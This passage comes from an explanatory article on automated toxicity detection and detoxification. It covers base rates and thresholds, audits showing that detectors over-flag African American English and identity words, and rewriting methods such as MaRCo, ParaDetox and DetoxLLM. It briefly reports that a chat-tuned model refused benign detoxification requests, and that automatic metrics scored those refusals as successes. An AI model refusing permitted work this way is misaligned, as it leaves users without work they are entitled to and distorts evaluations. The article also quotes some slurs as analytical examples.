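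$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

The share $b$ is called the base rate, and it can matter as much as the detector. If 20% of the comments were toxic, 82% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A test set with a much higher share of abuse than a site has will therefore make a detector look much more precise than it will be in use. At a base rate of 2%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% for half the flags to be correct.

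A second check can reduce false flags. Suppose a slower model reviews the 67,000 flagged comments and confirms 90% of the toxic ones and 10% of the harmless ones. That leaves 16,200 toxic and 4,900 harmless comments flagged, so 77% of the remaining flags are right. Overall recall falls to 81% because the second model also misses some toxic comments. These figures are probably optimistic, since the two models are likely to make mistakes on the same harmless comments.

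### Choosing the threshold

The table shows how raising the threshold might reduce false positives but miss more abuse in the same million comments. The row for 0.7 is the example above, and the other rows use invented error rates.

| Threshold | Toxic comments caught | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19,400 | 600 | 147,000 | 12% |
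| 0.7 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 9,800 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 2,940 | 73% |

To choose between the rows, the site has to decide how many false positives it would accept to avoid missing one toxic comment. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 catches 4,000 more toxic comments and flags 6,860 more harmless ones, which is about 1.7 false positives per extra catch. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 adds about 6.5 false positives per extra catch, and going from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 70. If missing a toxic comment is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the site should choose 0.7 from this table. If it is five times as bad, 0.9 is better.

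The same reasoning gives a rule for a single comment. If a miss is $k$ times as bad as a false positive, the site should flag any comment whose probability of being toxic is above

$$\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

For $k = 10$ this is about 9%. The rule requires the true probability that a comment is toxic, given the site's own mix of comments, and Perspective's score is not that probability. If 2% of the site's comments are toxic, a 9% probability corresponds to a threshold of about 0.83 on a score normalised to a dataset that is half toxic.

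The harm from a false positive depends on what happens to a flagged comment. If the site deletes it automatically, a false positive silences somebody. If a moderator reads it first, a false positive mainly takes up the moderator's time and delays the writer. At ten seconds per comment, reviewing the 67,000 comments flagged at 0.7 would take 186 hours, compared with 61 hours at 0.9. A site with few moderators may have to use the higher threshold even if it would prefer to catch more toxic comments.

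Perspective's documentation, as ModsysML reposts it, gives similar advice. A site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A publisher with a large team could read every comment and spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. The documentation recommends a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 for researchers removing toxic text from training data, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias. It advises against fully automated moderation at any threshold.

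A site can also use a detector's confidence to decide which posts people should review. Mazzoni and Failla tested a cut-off of 0.8, above which the detector's decision would stand without review. Jev's confidence was useful for this on several datasets, though it didn't consistently match how often Jev was right. Laya's confidence was less useful for finding errors.

Because of such differences, a site should measure error rates on its own comments before it chooses a threshold. This requires a large labelled sample, because toxic comments are rare. If 2% of comments are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 toxic ones. If the detector catches 18 of them, its measured recall is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The sample will contain even fewer toxic comments by or about any one minority group, so it can't show whether the detector makes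 more mistakes on those comments.

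## Testing the detector on dialects and identity words

A detector can wrongly flag one group of writers much more often than its overall error rate suggests. Suppose two groups each post 98,000 harmless comments, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the first group's comments and 10% of the second's. Its false positive rate across both groups is 7.5%. If a site deletes everything the detector flags, it deletes 4,900 harmless comments from the first group and 9,800 from the second.

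The difference adds up for people who comment often. If errors were independent, someone in the first group who posted 20 harmless comments would have a 64% chance of losing at least one, compared with 88% in the second group. Real errors tend to cluster, so a person whose everyday vocabulary triggers the detector could lose comments repeatedly while another person loses none.

The comparison with boiling food holds only if losses fall evenly on different writers and subjects. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for African American English (AAE), a dialect many Black Americans speak that has its own grammar and vocabulary, and for comments that mention groups such as gay people or Muslims.

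### How to audit a detector

The most direct audit compares false positive rates by group. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, add up the gaps between each group's rate and the overall rate:

$$\sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|,$$

where $\text{FPR}_t$ is the false positive rate for group $t$. In the example above, the two gaps of 2.5 percentage points add up to 5. The total is zero if the detector treats every group's harmless comments alike.

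Testing a detector for bias requires harmless comments from each group, but sites rarely know who their commenters are. Auditors of dialect bias usually rely on a collection of 59 million tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. They matched the tweets' locations with census data, found the words typical of Black and white neighbourhoods, and built a model that estimates how much of a tweet's language is African American English. An auditor can then run a detector on tweets from each dialect and compare how many it flags. But the tweets differ in content as well as dialect, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in toxicity.

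Paired sentences differ only in dialect, so any difference in score must come from the dialect. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, gives the example of "She is at the library studying" and its African American English equivalent, "She at the library studying". *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) adapts the idea to language models that judge toxicity. It takes statements that people have already rated, rewrites them in several dialects, and checks whether the model's judgments match the human ratings and stay the same across versions.

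To test identity words, an auditor can fill the gap in a template such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" with different groups. Dixon and colleagues made 77,000 test sentences this way. Half were toxic, such as "I hate all ___", so a detector could not pass by labelling every sentence harmless. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compare a detector's scores for a sentence before and after swapping its identity word. They report that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

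Templates isolate the effect of one word, but few people write the way templates do. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) instead provides real comments labeled with the groups they mention, and measures of bias that don't depend on the choice of threshold.

An audit also has to count the abuse that a detector misses. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that if an auditor reports only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A detector that recognises almost nothing in a language will rarely flag harmless comments in it, but it also won't protect that language's speakers from abuse.

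### The first audits

Dixon and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was about

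$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 58\%.$$

A classifier that treated the word as a sign of abuse would therefore usually have been right in training, but it would be wrong about nearly everyone who uses the word to describe themselves.

Dialect can cause the same kind of error without any identity word. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English, the second sentence means the same as the first and isn't rude.

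To measure the effect at scale, they trained classifiers on two widely used Twitter datasets, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. The first classifier labelled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets "offensive", compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, their term for language typical of white users. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets "abusive", compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

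Accuracy alone would not have revealed the first classifier's bias against African American English (AAE). It was 94.3% accurate on AAE tweets and 87.5% accurate on white-aligned ones. Raters had labelled most of the AAE tweets in the dataset offensive, so the classifier could score well on them by calling nearly all of them offensive.

Those false positive rates depend on the raters' labels being correct. If the raters marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the classifier would be counted as correct when it agreed with them, and the rates would understate how many harmless tweets it flagged. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier labelled Black users' tweets offensive about 1.5 times as often as white users' tweets. This comparison avoids guessing race from dialect, but it assumes that the two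 groups' tweets are equally toxic on average.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern with five datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each and compared its predictions for AAE and white-aligned tweets. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave AAE tweets a negative label more often. The largest gap was for "offensive" language, which one classifier predicted for 17.3% of AAE tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned ones. The two exceptions were labels for racism, which the classifiers hardly ever predicted.

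Some of the gap could come from words that are more common in one set of tweets. Davidson and colleagues checked this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with a spelling of a racial slur that Black Americans often use innocuously, one classifier labelled AAE tweets "offensive" 1.2 times as often as white-aligned ones, down from 2.7 times, and labelled white-aligned tweets hate speech slightly more often. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, however, another classifier predicted hate speech for 7.4% of AAE tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones. Vocabulary seems to explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it. The tweets had no reliable labels for abuse or for the author's race, so Davidson and colleagues couldn't determine exactly how much of the gap is error.

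### Where the gap comes from

Some of the bias enters when researchers collect examples. Abuse is rare, so they often search for tweets containing words from a list of slurs and insults. Some of those words are common in AAE, so the search returns many AAE tweets that raters then mark as offensive. A similar problem affects identity words. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Moderation* that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, were labelled "hate speech". A classifier can learn very little from such data about how people mention these groups in ordinary conversation.

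Raters add to the bias if they don't know the dialect. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets and three groups of paid raters. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the tweet with its author's likely race. The table shows how often raters answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

| What raters saw | Could offend anyone | Offends the rater |
|---|---|---|
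| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made raters significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone. Only the information about race significantly changed how often they were offended themselves.

This is good evidence that the labels depend on what raters know, but it doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate. The instructions also told the two informed groups that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, which hinted at the answer. About three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment had no reference labels from AAE speakers, so some of the tweets that raters stopped flagging may have been abusive.

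Knowing the dialect may also not be enough. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. One classifier in Davidson and colleagues' audit was trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, but it still labelled AAE tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

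The third cause is missing context. HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, includes "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". "Queer" is an insult in the first and a source of pride in the second. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four models in the original 2021 HateCheck test correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The same models did almost perfectly on harmless profanity such as "That's a great fucking idea". The likely reason is that training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

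In those examples the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear, but sometimes the text alone isn't enough. Drag queens trade mock insults partly as practice for dealing with hostility from outsiders. When researchers ran the tweets of well-known American drag queens through Perspective, it rated many of the accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

### Whether newer detectors still show the gap

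Commercial services still had a large gap for identity words in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to Perspective. One test used ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. When they replaced majority-group words with minority-group ones in otherwise identical sentences, the word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average.

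The bias varied by group and company. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in the swap test, and words for Latino people often scored lower than words for white people. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

At least one widely used open classifier still gives tweets in AAE higher toxicity scores than tweets in standard American English. Ghimire ran toxic-bert, which its developers trained on Jigsaw's data, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard American English. AAE tweets were more likely to score above the threshold at every setting except the extreme ends of the scale. The two sets of tweets weren't matched for content, and Ghimire assumed that all of them were harmless, so the result is stronger evidence of a gap in scores than of a gap in errors.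 The classifier is also an older design, and its developers now recommend a successor.

More capable models detect hateful text better, but the improvement varies by language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a word list to two current guard models, in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones that looked similar, and compared the results with those of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Greater capability improved the results in nine languages, but those for Arabic and Hindi in Latin script stayed close to chance, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

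Much of the evidence on how language models treat AAE concerns judgments related to toxicity, such as identifying emotions. The 2025 study *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* found that the strongest models it tested wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE tweets, and that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, missed joy in them 3.5 to 4 times as often. A moderation system that reads joy as anger could easily flag banter as abuse.

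*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. On paired texts, these models matched people's preferences 4% less accurately on average when the text was in AAE, and they often gave a higher score to the version in mainstream white English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten language models. All ten associated AAE speakers with more negative adjectives when the question was about a roommate, and nine did when it was about a neighbour.

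Safety training may hide this bias without removing it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which models gave positive descriptions of African Americans when the prompt named their race, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. An audit that only swaps words such as "Black" and "white" could therefore pass a model that still penalises AAE.

### Reducing the gap

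A site could try to fix the opening example by raising the threshold for the second group until that group's false positive rate fell to 5%. But the site would have to guess each writer's dialect. Sabadin and colleagues point out that a less sensitive detector also gives the dialect's speakers less protection from abuse.

Adding harmless examples addresses the cause more directly. Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained words such as "gay" and added them to the training data as non-toxic text. They added enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each word into line with the rest of the data, separately for texts of different lengths. The total gap in false positive rates fell by 29%, while the classifier's overall performance barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. A substantial gap remained, and somebody had to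 list the identity words in advance.

Microsoft Research's *(De)ToxiGen* (2022) extends this approach to a much larger scale. It explains that older datasets contained few neutral sentences about minority groups, and that writing hateful ones can harm people's mental health. The researchers therefore gave a language model examples of neutral or subtly hateful statements and had it write more in the same style. For some of the text, they also steered the model towards statements that an existing detector would misclassify. The resulting dataset, ToxiGen, contains 274,000 statements about 13 groups. Training existing detectors further on it significantly improved their performance on three human-written datasets.

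The main limit is the quality of the labels. People who checked samples of the ordinary output found that neutral prompts produced harmless text 95.2% of the time, but hateful prompts produced toxic text only 67.7% of the time. With the steering method, the second figure fell to 40.3%. Labelling each statement according to its prompt would therefore teach the detector that many harmless statements are hateful. Neutral statements about a group also don't show a detector how members of that group write, so they can't be expected to fix dialect errors.

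Developers can adapt a detector to a dialect by retraining it on local text. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) did this for Singlish, a variety of English with words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. General detectors miss much of the abuse written in Singlish. For example, one slur for Indians comes from the initials of a trade agreement, and a detector not trained on local text has no basis for flagging it as an insult.

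Foo and Khoo collected 138,000 comments from Singaporean forums and had three language models label them, using instructions that explained local slang. They trained their main classifier, LionGuard, only on the roughly 100,000 comments where all three models agreed. Its average precision across all levels of recall was 0.819, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.588 for Perspective and 0.459 for Llama Guard.

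Most of that improvement came from catching more abuse. At a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard had 81% recall and 63% precision, compared with 56% and 74% for OpenAI's service. For every 100 unsafe comments, LionGuard would catch 81 and wrongly flag about 48 harmless ones, while OpenAI's service would catch 56 and wrongly flag about 20. At that threshold, Singlish speakers would get better protection but lose more harmless comments.

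The comparison also favours LionGuard, because the test labels came from the same three language models as its training labels. Foo and Khoo checked some of the test labels against the judgments of Singaporean raters. When all three raters agreed with each other and all three models did too, the raters' and models' labels matched 94.1% of the time. But the raters were unanimous about whether a comment was unsafe for only 52.9% of the texts, so the check provides little evidence about the disputed cases. Slang also changes, so a detector trained on comments from 2020 to 2023 will need new examples.

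Local detectors don't have to be large. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes a detector for ten African languages with 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its results were competitive with those of ShieldGemma, which has 9 billion parameters. The smaller detector still performed better in English than in the African languages.

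## Rewriting toxic text while keeping its content

When a detector flags a comment, a site can try to rewrite it politely while keeping what it says. This is easy for a comment that makes a point, such as a complaint about the water office. But some comments consist only of a slur and a threat, and a program that has to turn them into something polite can only invent content. A rewriting system therefore needs a way to decide which comments to rewrite.

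### Texts that cannot be rewritten

Researchers call a toxic text "detoxifiable" if a rewrite can remove the toxicity without changing the meaning. Many toxic texts are not detoxifiable, even when a person rewrites them. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, had native speakers rewrite toxic sentences, mostly from social media. The speakers succeeded with 1,103 of 3,521 sentences in German (31%), 1,007 of 2,328 in Hindi (43%) and 1,181 of 2,100 in Arabic (56%). These shares depend on the source. For example, the German sentences included hate speech about politics, and the project's rules excluded messages of deep hatred towards a person or group.

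The share can be lower still on an anonymous forum. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, report that a Japanese graduate student reviewed 3,488 forum sentences flagged by a word list and rewrote only 600. Some of the others weren't toxic, but most contained only abuse. This weakens the case for rewriting everything on a board like 4chan, since a program would have to drop much of the text or invent content to replace it.

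More severely toxic texts are also harder to rewrite without losing their content. In the French part of the same project, a language model judged which sentences were worth trying to rewrite. It rejected about half of those with a Perspective score of at least 0.75, but only 22% of those between 0.5 and 0.75.

One way to handle texts that can't be detoxified without changing their meaning is to rewrite everything and check afterwards. DetoxLLM, the system presented in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024), explains why a text is toxic and writes a civil version. A second, smaller model then compares the two texts, and the system warns the user if their meanings differ.

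The researchers tested this second model on rewrites by people and on DetoxLLM's rewrites of texts that people had given up on rewriting. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 79% for a similar model trained on ordinary paraphrases. A user who relies on its warnings will therefore sometimes trust a rewrite that has changed the meaning.

Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *To Paraphrase or Not*, sort the comments first. In their method, DID, a language model receives a comment and its type of toxicity, such as harassment or discrimination. It marks the comment for filtering in any of three cases:

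- The comment is so malicious that no civil version could mean the same.
- Removing the toxicity would also remove the core of the message.
- The comment is spam or gibberish.

For each remaining comment, the model first writes out what the comment means, including what it only implies, and then rewrites it. A toxicity classifier scores the result. If the score is still too high, the comment goes back to the sorting step with a record of the failed attempt, and the model can then filter it out instead.

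Ke and colleagues tried rewriting toxic comments from Xiaohongshu, a large Chinese social network, while keeping their content, using the language model DeepSeek-R1. The share of comments handled successfully, which includes those correctly filtered, rose from 45.9% with a plain prompt to 92.3% with their system. The system successfully rewrote 73% of the comments that counted as detoxifiable.

These two figures limit how much it can have rewritten. If a share $d$ of the comments was detoxifiable, the overall success rate is at most

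$$0.73d + (1-d),$$

which reaches 92.3% only if $d$ is about 29% or less. The system must therefore have filtered at least 71% of the comments, and it successfully rewrote at most 21%. Filtering may well have been right for most of them, but a site that adopted the method to avoid deleting comments would still delete most of the ones it flagged.

A separate test with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, measured each step's contribution. Adding only the sorting step raised overall success from 47.8% to 69.4%, but success on comments that could be detoxified rose only from 47.8% to 49.3%. Having the model write out a comment's meaning before rewriting it raised that figure more, to 58.3%.

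### Replacing the toxic words

The simplest rewriter deletes every word on a list. This would turn "The idiots at the water office billed me twice" into "The at the water office billed me twice". A better program finds the toxic word and replaces it with something suitable.

*Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses three copies of BART, a small language model that fills gaps in text, to rewrite toxic text. The first copy, the base model, is unchanged. The second, the expert, was trained further on a million non-toxic comments, and the third, the anti-expert, on 100,000 toxic ones.

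To find the toxic words, MaRCo hides each word in turn and gets the probabilities that the expert and the anti-expert assign to every word that could fill the gap. In "The ___ at the water office billed me twice", the expert might favour "staff" and the anti-expert "idiots". For most other gaps in the sentence, their predictions would be similar. The program measures the disagreement at position $i$ as

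$$d_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left(p^+(x) - p^-(x)\right)\ln\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)},$$

where $p^+$ is the expert's probability for a word $x$ and $p^-$ is the anti-expert's. It then divides each result by the sentence's average and masks every word that comes out above 1.2.

With the invented probabilities in the table below, the disagreement at "idiots" is 1.54. If it is 0.1 at each of the other eight words, the average is 0.26. "Idiots" then scores 5.9 and the others 0.4, so the program masks only "idiots".

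To fill the gap, MaRCo combines the three models' probabilities:

$$P(x) \propto p(x)\,\frac{p^+(x)^{\alpha_1}}{p^-(x)^{\alpha_2}}.$$

Here $p$ is the base model's probability, and the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how strongly the expert and the anti-expert influence the choice. The base model receives the original sentence, so it strongly favours the original word. The other two receive the masked version. With both weights set to 1 and only three candidate words, the calculation looks like this:

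| Candidate | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Base × expert ÷ anti-expert | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 6% |
| staff | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.408 | 85% |
| people | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.040 | 8% |

The program writes "staff". For one dataset, Hallinan and colleagues used weights of 1.5 and 4.25, which would raise its probability above 99%.

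The masking step will often also hide harmless words, because its cut-off depends on the sentence's own average. The filling step can put them back. If the expert and the anti-expert assign roughly the same probabilities to the words that could fill a gap, the filling step restores the original word because the base model gives it the highest probability.

MaRCo reduced toxicity on all three of its test sets. On quotations from a blog about everyday slights, the average Perspective score fell from 0.272 to 0.141. On hate speech that people had written to fool detectors, it fell from 0.578 to 0.277. Human raters judged MaRCo's rewrites less toxic than those of two earlier methods about twice as often as the reverse.

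Some of its rewrites are civil but misstate what the writer said. MaRCo changed one person's racist complaint about where they lived, "There's so many black people around", to "There's so many people around", a complaint about crowding that the writer never made. Part of the fall in the toxicity score may come from removing the word "black", since detectors tend to score words for minority groups too high. In another example, MaRCo turned a claim that Black people are inferior into "It is totally fair to say that some people are wrong". Under Ke and colleagues' criteria, a system should filter the original claim instead of rewriting it.

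XDetox, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the mask-and-fill procedure but masks the words that it estimates contribute most to a toxicity classifier's score. It then generates several versions and keeps the least toxic one. Selecting words this way can make the masking more precise, but any bias in the classifier also affects which words XDetox replaces.

Replacing single words does little when the whole sentence expresses contempt. In Ke and colleagues' test on Jigsaw's English comments, the word-replacement method MaRCo succeeded on 5.4%, while Llama 3.3 succeeded on 79.2% with a plain prompt.

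### Training on pairs of sentences

A model can also learn to rewrite from examples of toxic sentences paired with civil versions. ParaDetox, which Logacheva and colleagues published in 2022, is the best-known collection. Dementieva and colleagues describe how it came together in three steps:

1. One worker rewrites a toxic sentence politely, or skips it if that is impossible.
2. Workers check whether the two sentences mean the same.
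3. Workers check whether the new sentence is still offensive.

Training then adjusts a language model so that, given the toxic sentence, it is more likely to produce the human rewrite. The English training set has 19,744 pairs. In one, "lol i'm just f*ckin with ya!" becomes "lol i'm just playing with ya!"

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, explain that detoxification research defines toxicity as vulgar or profane language, whether or not it attacks anyone. By that definition, even "I f*cking love this movie!!" is toxic. A model trained on pairs of toxic and rewritten text that follow this definition learns to remove friendly swearing, so it is likely to alter the harmless African American English that detectors already over-flag.

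ParaDetox models also tend to make small changes, often just deleting the strongest words. Khondaker and colleagues compared one with their own DetoxLLM, which learned from pairs that ChatGPT had written. Across several platforms, a classifier judged 96% of DetoxLLM's rewrites non-toxic, compared with 68% of ParaDetox's. But DetoxLLM's rewrites were less similar to the originals, averaging 58% similarity to ParaDetox's 82%. Khondaker and colleagues accept the lower similarity because they consider removing toxicity more important than avoiding a few changes.

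Human raters partly agreed with them. They gave one of the top two grades to 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites and 40.6% of ParaDetox's. DetoxLLM also handled disguised swear words such as "sh*t" better. It produced civil rewrites that kept the meaning for 12 of 15 test sentences, while ParaDetox did so for two.

However, DetoxLLM uses a much larger language model than the original ParaDetox system. When Khondaker and colleagues trained that larger model on ParaDetox's human-written pairs, it scored 60% on a combined measure of civility, similarity and fluency, compared with 55% for DetoxLLM. Human-written pairs may therefore still be better training data when keeping the content matters.

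### Where editors delete and where they rephrase

The pairs of toxic texts and their rewrites also show how people remove toxicity while keeping the content. Dementieva and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the edits in 1,000 human rewrites for each of nine languages.

| Language | Toxic phrase deleted | Toxic phrase rephrased | New wording inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 60% | 26% | 14% |
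| Hindi | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| Amharic | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| German | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| Ukrainian | 37% | 59% | 4% |
| Arabic | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| English | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Russian | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| Chinese | 14% | 84% | 2% |

Some of the variation must come from differences between the languages. A swear word that only adds emphasis is easy to delete, but one that serves as the subject or verb needs a replacement. For example, "What the f*ck is this about?" keeps its meaning without the swearing, but "they're both f*cked up" needs other words to say what's wrong with them.

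The table doesn't prove that Spanish insults can be deleted with less loss of content than Chinese ones, because the source texts also differed. The Chinese sentences, for example, were filtered to keep only those in which fewer than half the words were toxic. In some languages, two or three people did all the rewriting, so their personal habits could affect the percentages. Instructions matter too, and for the six languages added in 2025, organisers told annotators to delete only as a last resort.

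A rewriter trained on these pairs is likely to copy the editors' habits. If they usually deleted insults, it will learn to delete them too, even where the insult was part of the argument. In the comment about Donald Trump, for example, rephrasing "misogynist" as "he treats women badly" would keep the writer's reason.

### Prompting a large model

A large language model can rewrite toxic text without special training if the prompt explains the task and gives a few examples. Models trained to avoid harmful output sometimes refuse, as Khondaker and colleagues found with the chat version of Llama 2, and an automatic toxicity test then counts the refusal as a successful rewrite.

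Choosing examples that match the sentence being rewritten can help. In the nine-language study, Dementieva and colleagues sorted the toxic sentences in each language into three groups by features such as tone. In English, one group was mostly vulgar, and deleting the profanity was usually enough. Another was condescending or prejudiced and needed more rephrasing. The third was playful, and editors often added something neutral or polite. GPT-4 first assigned each new sentence to a group, then received an explanation and an example for that group.

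This raised the average score only from 0.324 to 0.331. It helped in seven languages, but the English score fell from 0.475 to 0.326 and the Amharic score also dropped. On this evidence, advice tailored to the type of insult is not reliably better than a few ordinary examples.

El Attar and colleagues instead put the toxic words in the prompt. Their program looks up each word of the sentence in a list for that language and adds an instruction to remove the words it found while keeping the meaning and style. The lists range from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian. Across 15 languages, GPT-4.1-mini's average score rose from 0.33 to 0.41, and the older GPT-3.5's rose from 0.15 to 0.32.

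GPT-4.1-mini improved mostly by keeping more of the original text. Its similarity score rose from 0.74 to 0.85, while its score for removing toxicity fell from 0.82 to 0.74. A model told which words to change seems to leave the rest of the sentence alone. This is useful where over-filtering is the main concern, but it also lets through more toxicity that isn't in a listed word.

The prompt without the word list contained only an instruction to "detoxify" the sentence and didn't mention meaning or style, so some of the gain may come from the extra instruction in the other prompt. El Attar and colleagues had trained models on sentence pairs, from which the models had already learned what to remove and what to keep. The same change of prompt helped these models, but it helped the best one less, raising its score from 0.42 to 0.45.

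El Attar and colleagues tested only explicitly toxic comments, and they acknowledge that even some of these keep their toxic meaning after every listed word is removed.

### Training with rewards for civility and fidelity

Training on sentence pairs gives a model one acceptable rewrite of each sentence. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (Ziegenbein et al., 2024) uses scores instead, so it doesn't need human rewrites for training. A language model rewrites an argument, one program scores how appropriate the result is, and another scores how much of the content it keeps. Training combines the two scores into a reward and adjusts the model to make high-reward rewrites more likely.

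The weights on civility and fidelity in the reward determine which rewrites the model learns to produce. Suppose that one rewrite of the water complaint keeps the double bill and the unanswered letter, and scores 0.9 for both civility and fidelity. A vaguer one, "I have some concerns about the water office", scores 1.0 for civility and 0.4 for fidelity. If the two scores count equally, the detailed rewrite gets a reward of 0.9 and the vague one gets 0.7. If civility counts for 90% of the reward, the detailed rewrite still gets 0.9 but the vague one gets 0.94, so training would favour the vague rewrite.

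Ziegenbein and colleagues tried several weightings and had people assess the results. Their method made arguments more appropriate while largely preserving the content, and it outperformed both prompting and human rewrites. It also works on a whole argument, so it can move or add material where a sentence-by-sentence rewriter can't.

The main weakness of this method is bias in the scoring programs. If the civility scorer penalises African American English, rewrites into standard English earn a higher reward, and the model learns to remove the dialect. A biased detector also penalises the dialect, but users at least know that the site has deleted their comments.

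### The TextDetox 2025 contest

TextDetox, a public contest for rewriting systems, allows direct comparison of most of these methods. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024) covered nine languages, and the 2025 contest added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English, written in the Latin alphabet). The organisers supplied 400 training pairs for each of the original languages, in addition to the larger English and Russian collections, but none for the new ones. Each system had to rewrite 600 toxic sentences per language.

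The main score multiplies ratings for civility, similarity and fluency, each between 0 and 1. The table gives average scores for selected entries.

| System | Nine languages with training pairs | Six new languages |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.847 |
| ducanhhbtt (trained Gemma 3) | 0.685 | 0.643 |
| MetaDetox (prompted DeepSeek) | 0.685 | 0.609 |
| mT0 trained on pairs | 0.675 | 0.572 |
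| GPT-4 with a basic prompt | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| Copying the toxic text | 0.475 | 0.482 |

The winning team, ducanhhbtt, trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and gave it relevant examples in the prompt. MetaDetox came a close second without training. It had DeepSeek reason step by step and write several versions, then kept the one with the best balance of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

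Both were only slightly ahead of mT0, an older multilingual model. A version of it trained on sentence pairs had been one of the best systems in the 2024 contest, and the organisers used it as a baseline for 2025. GPT-4 with a basic prompt was behind mT0 where training pairs existed and slightly ahead where they didn't. Dementieva and colleagues conclude that prompting alone isn't enough, but MetaDetox's result suggests that careful prompting can be enough. The models in the contest are also well behind the best ones available today.

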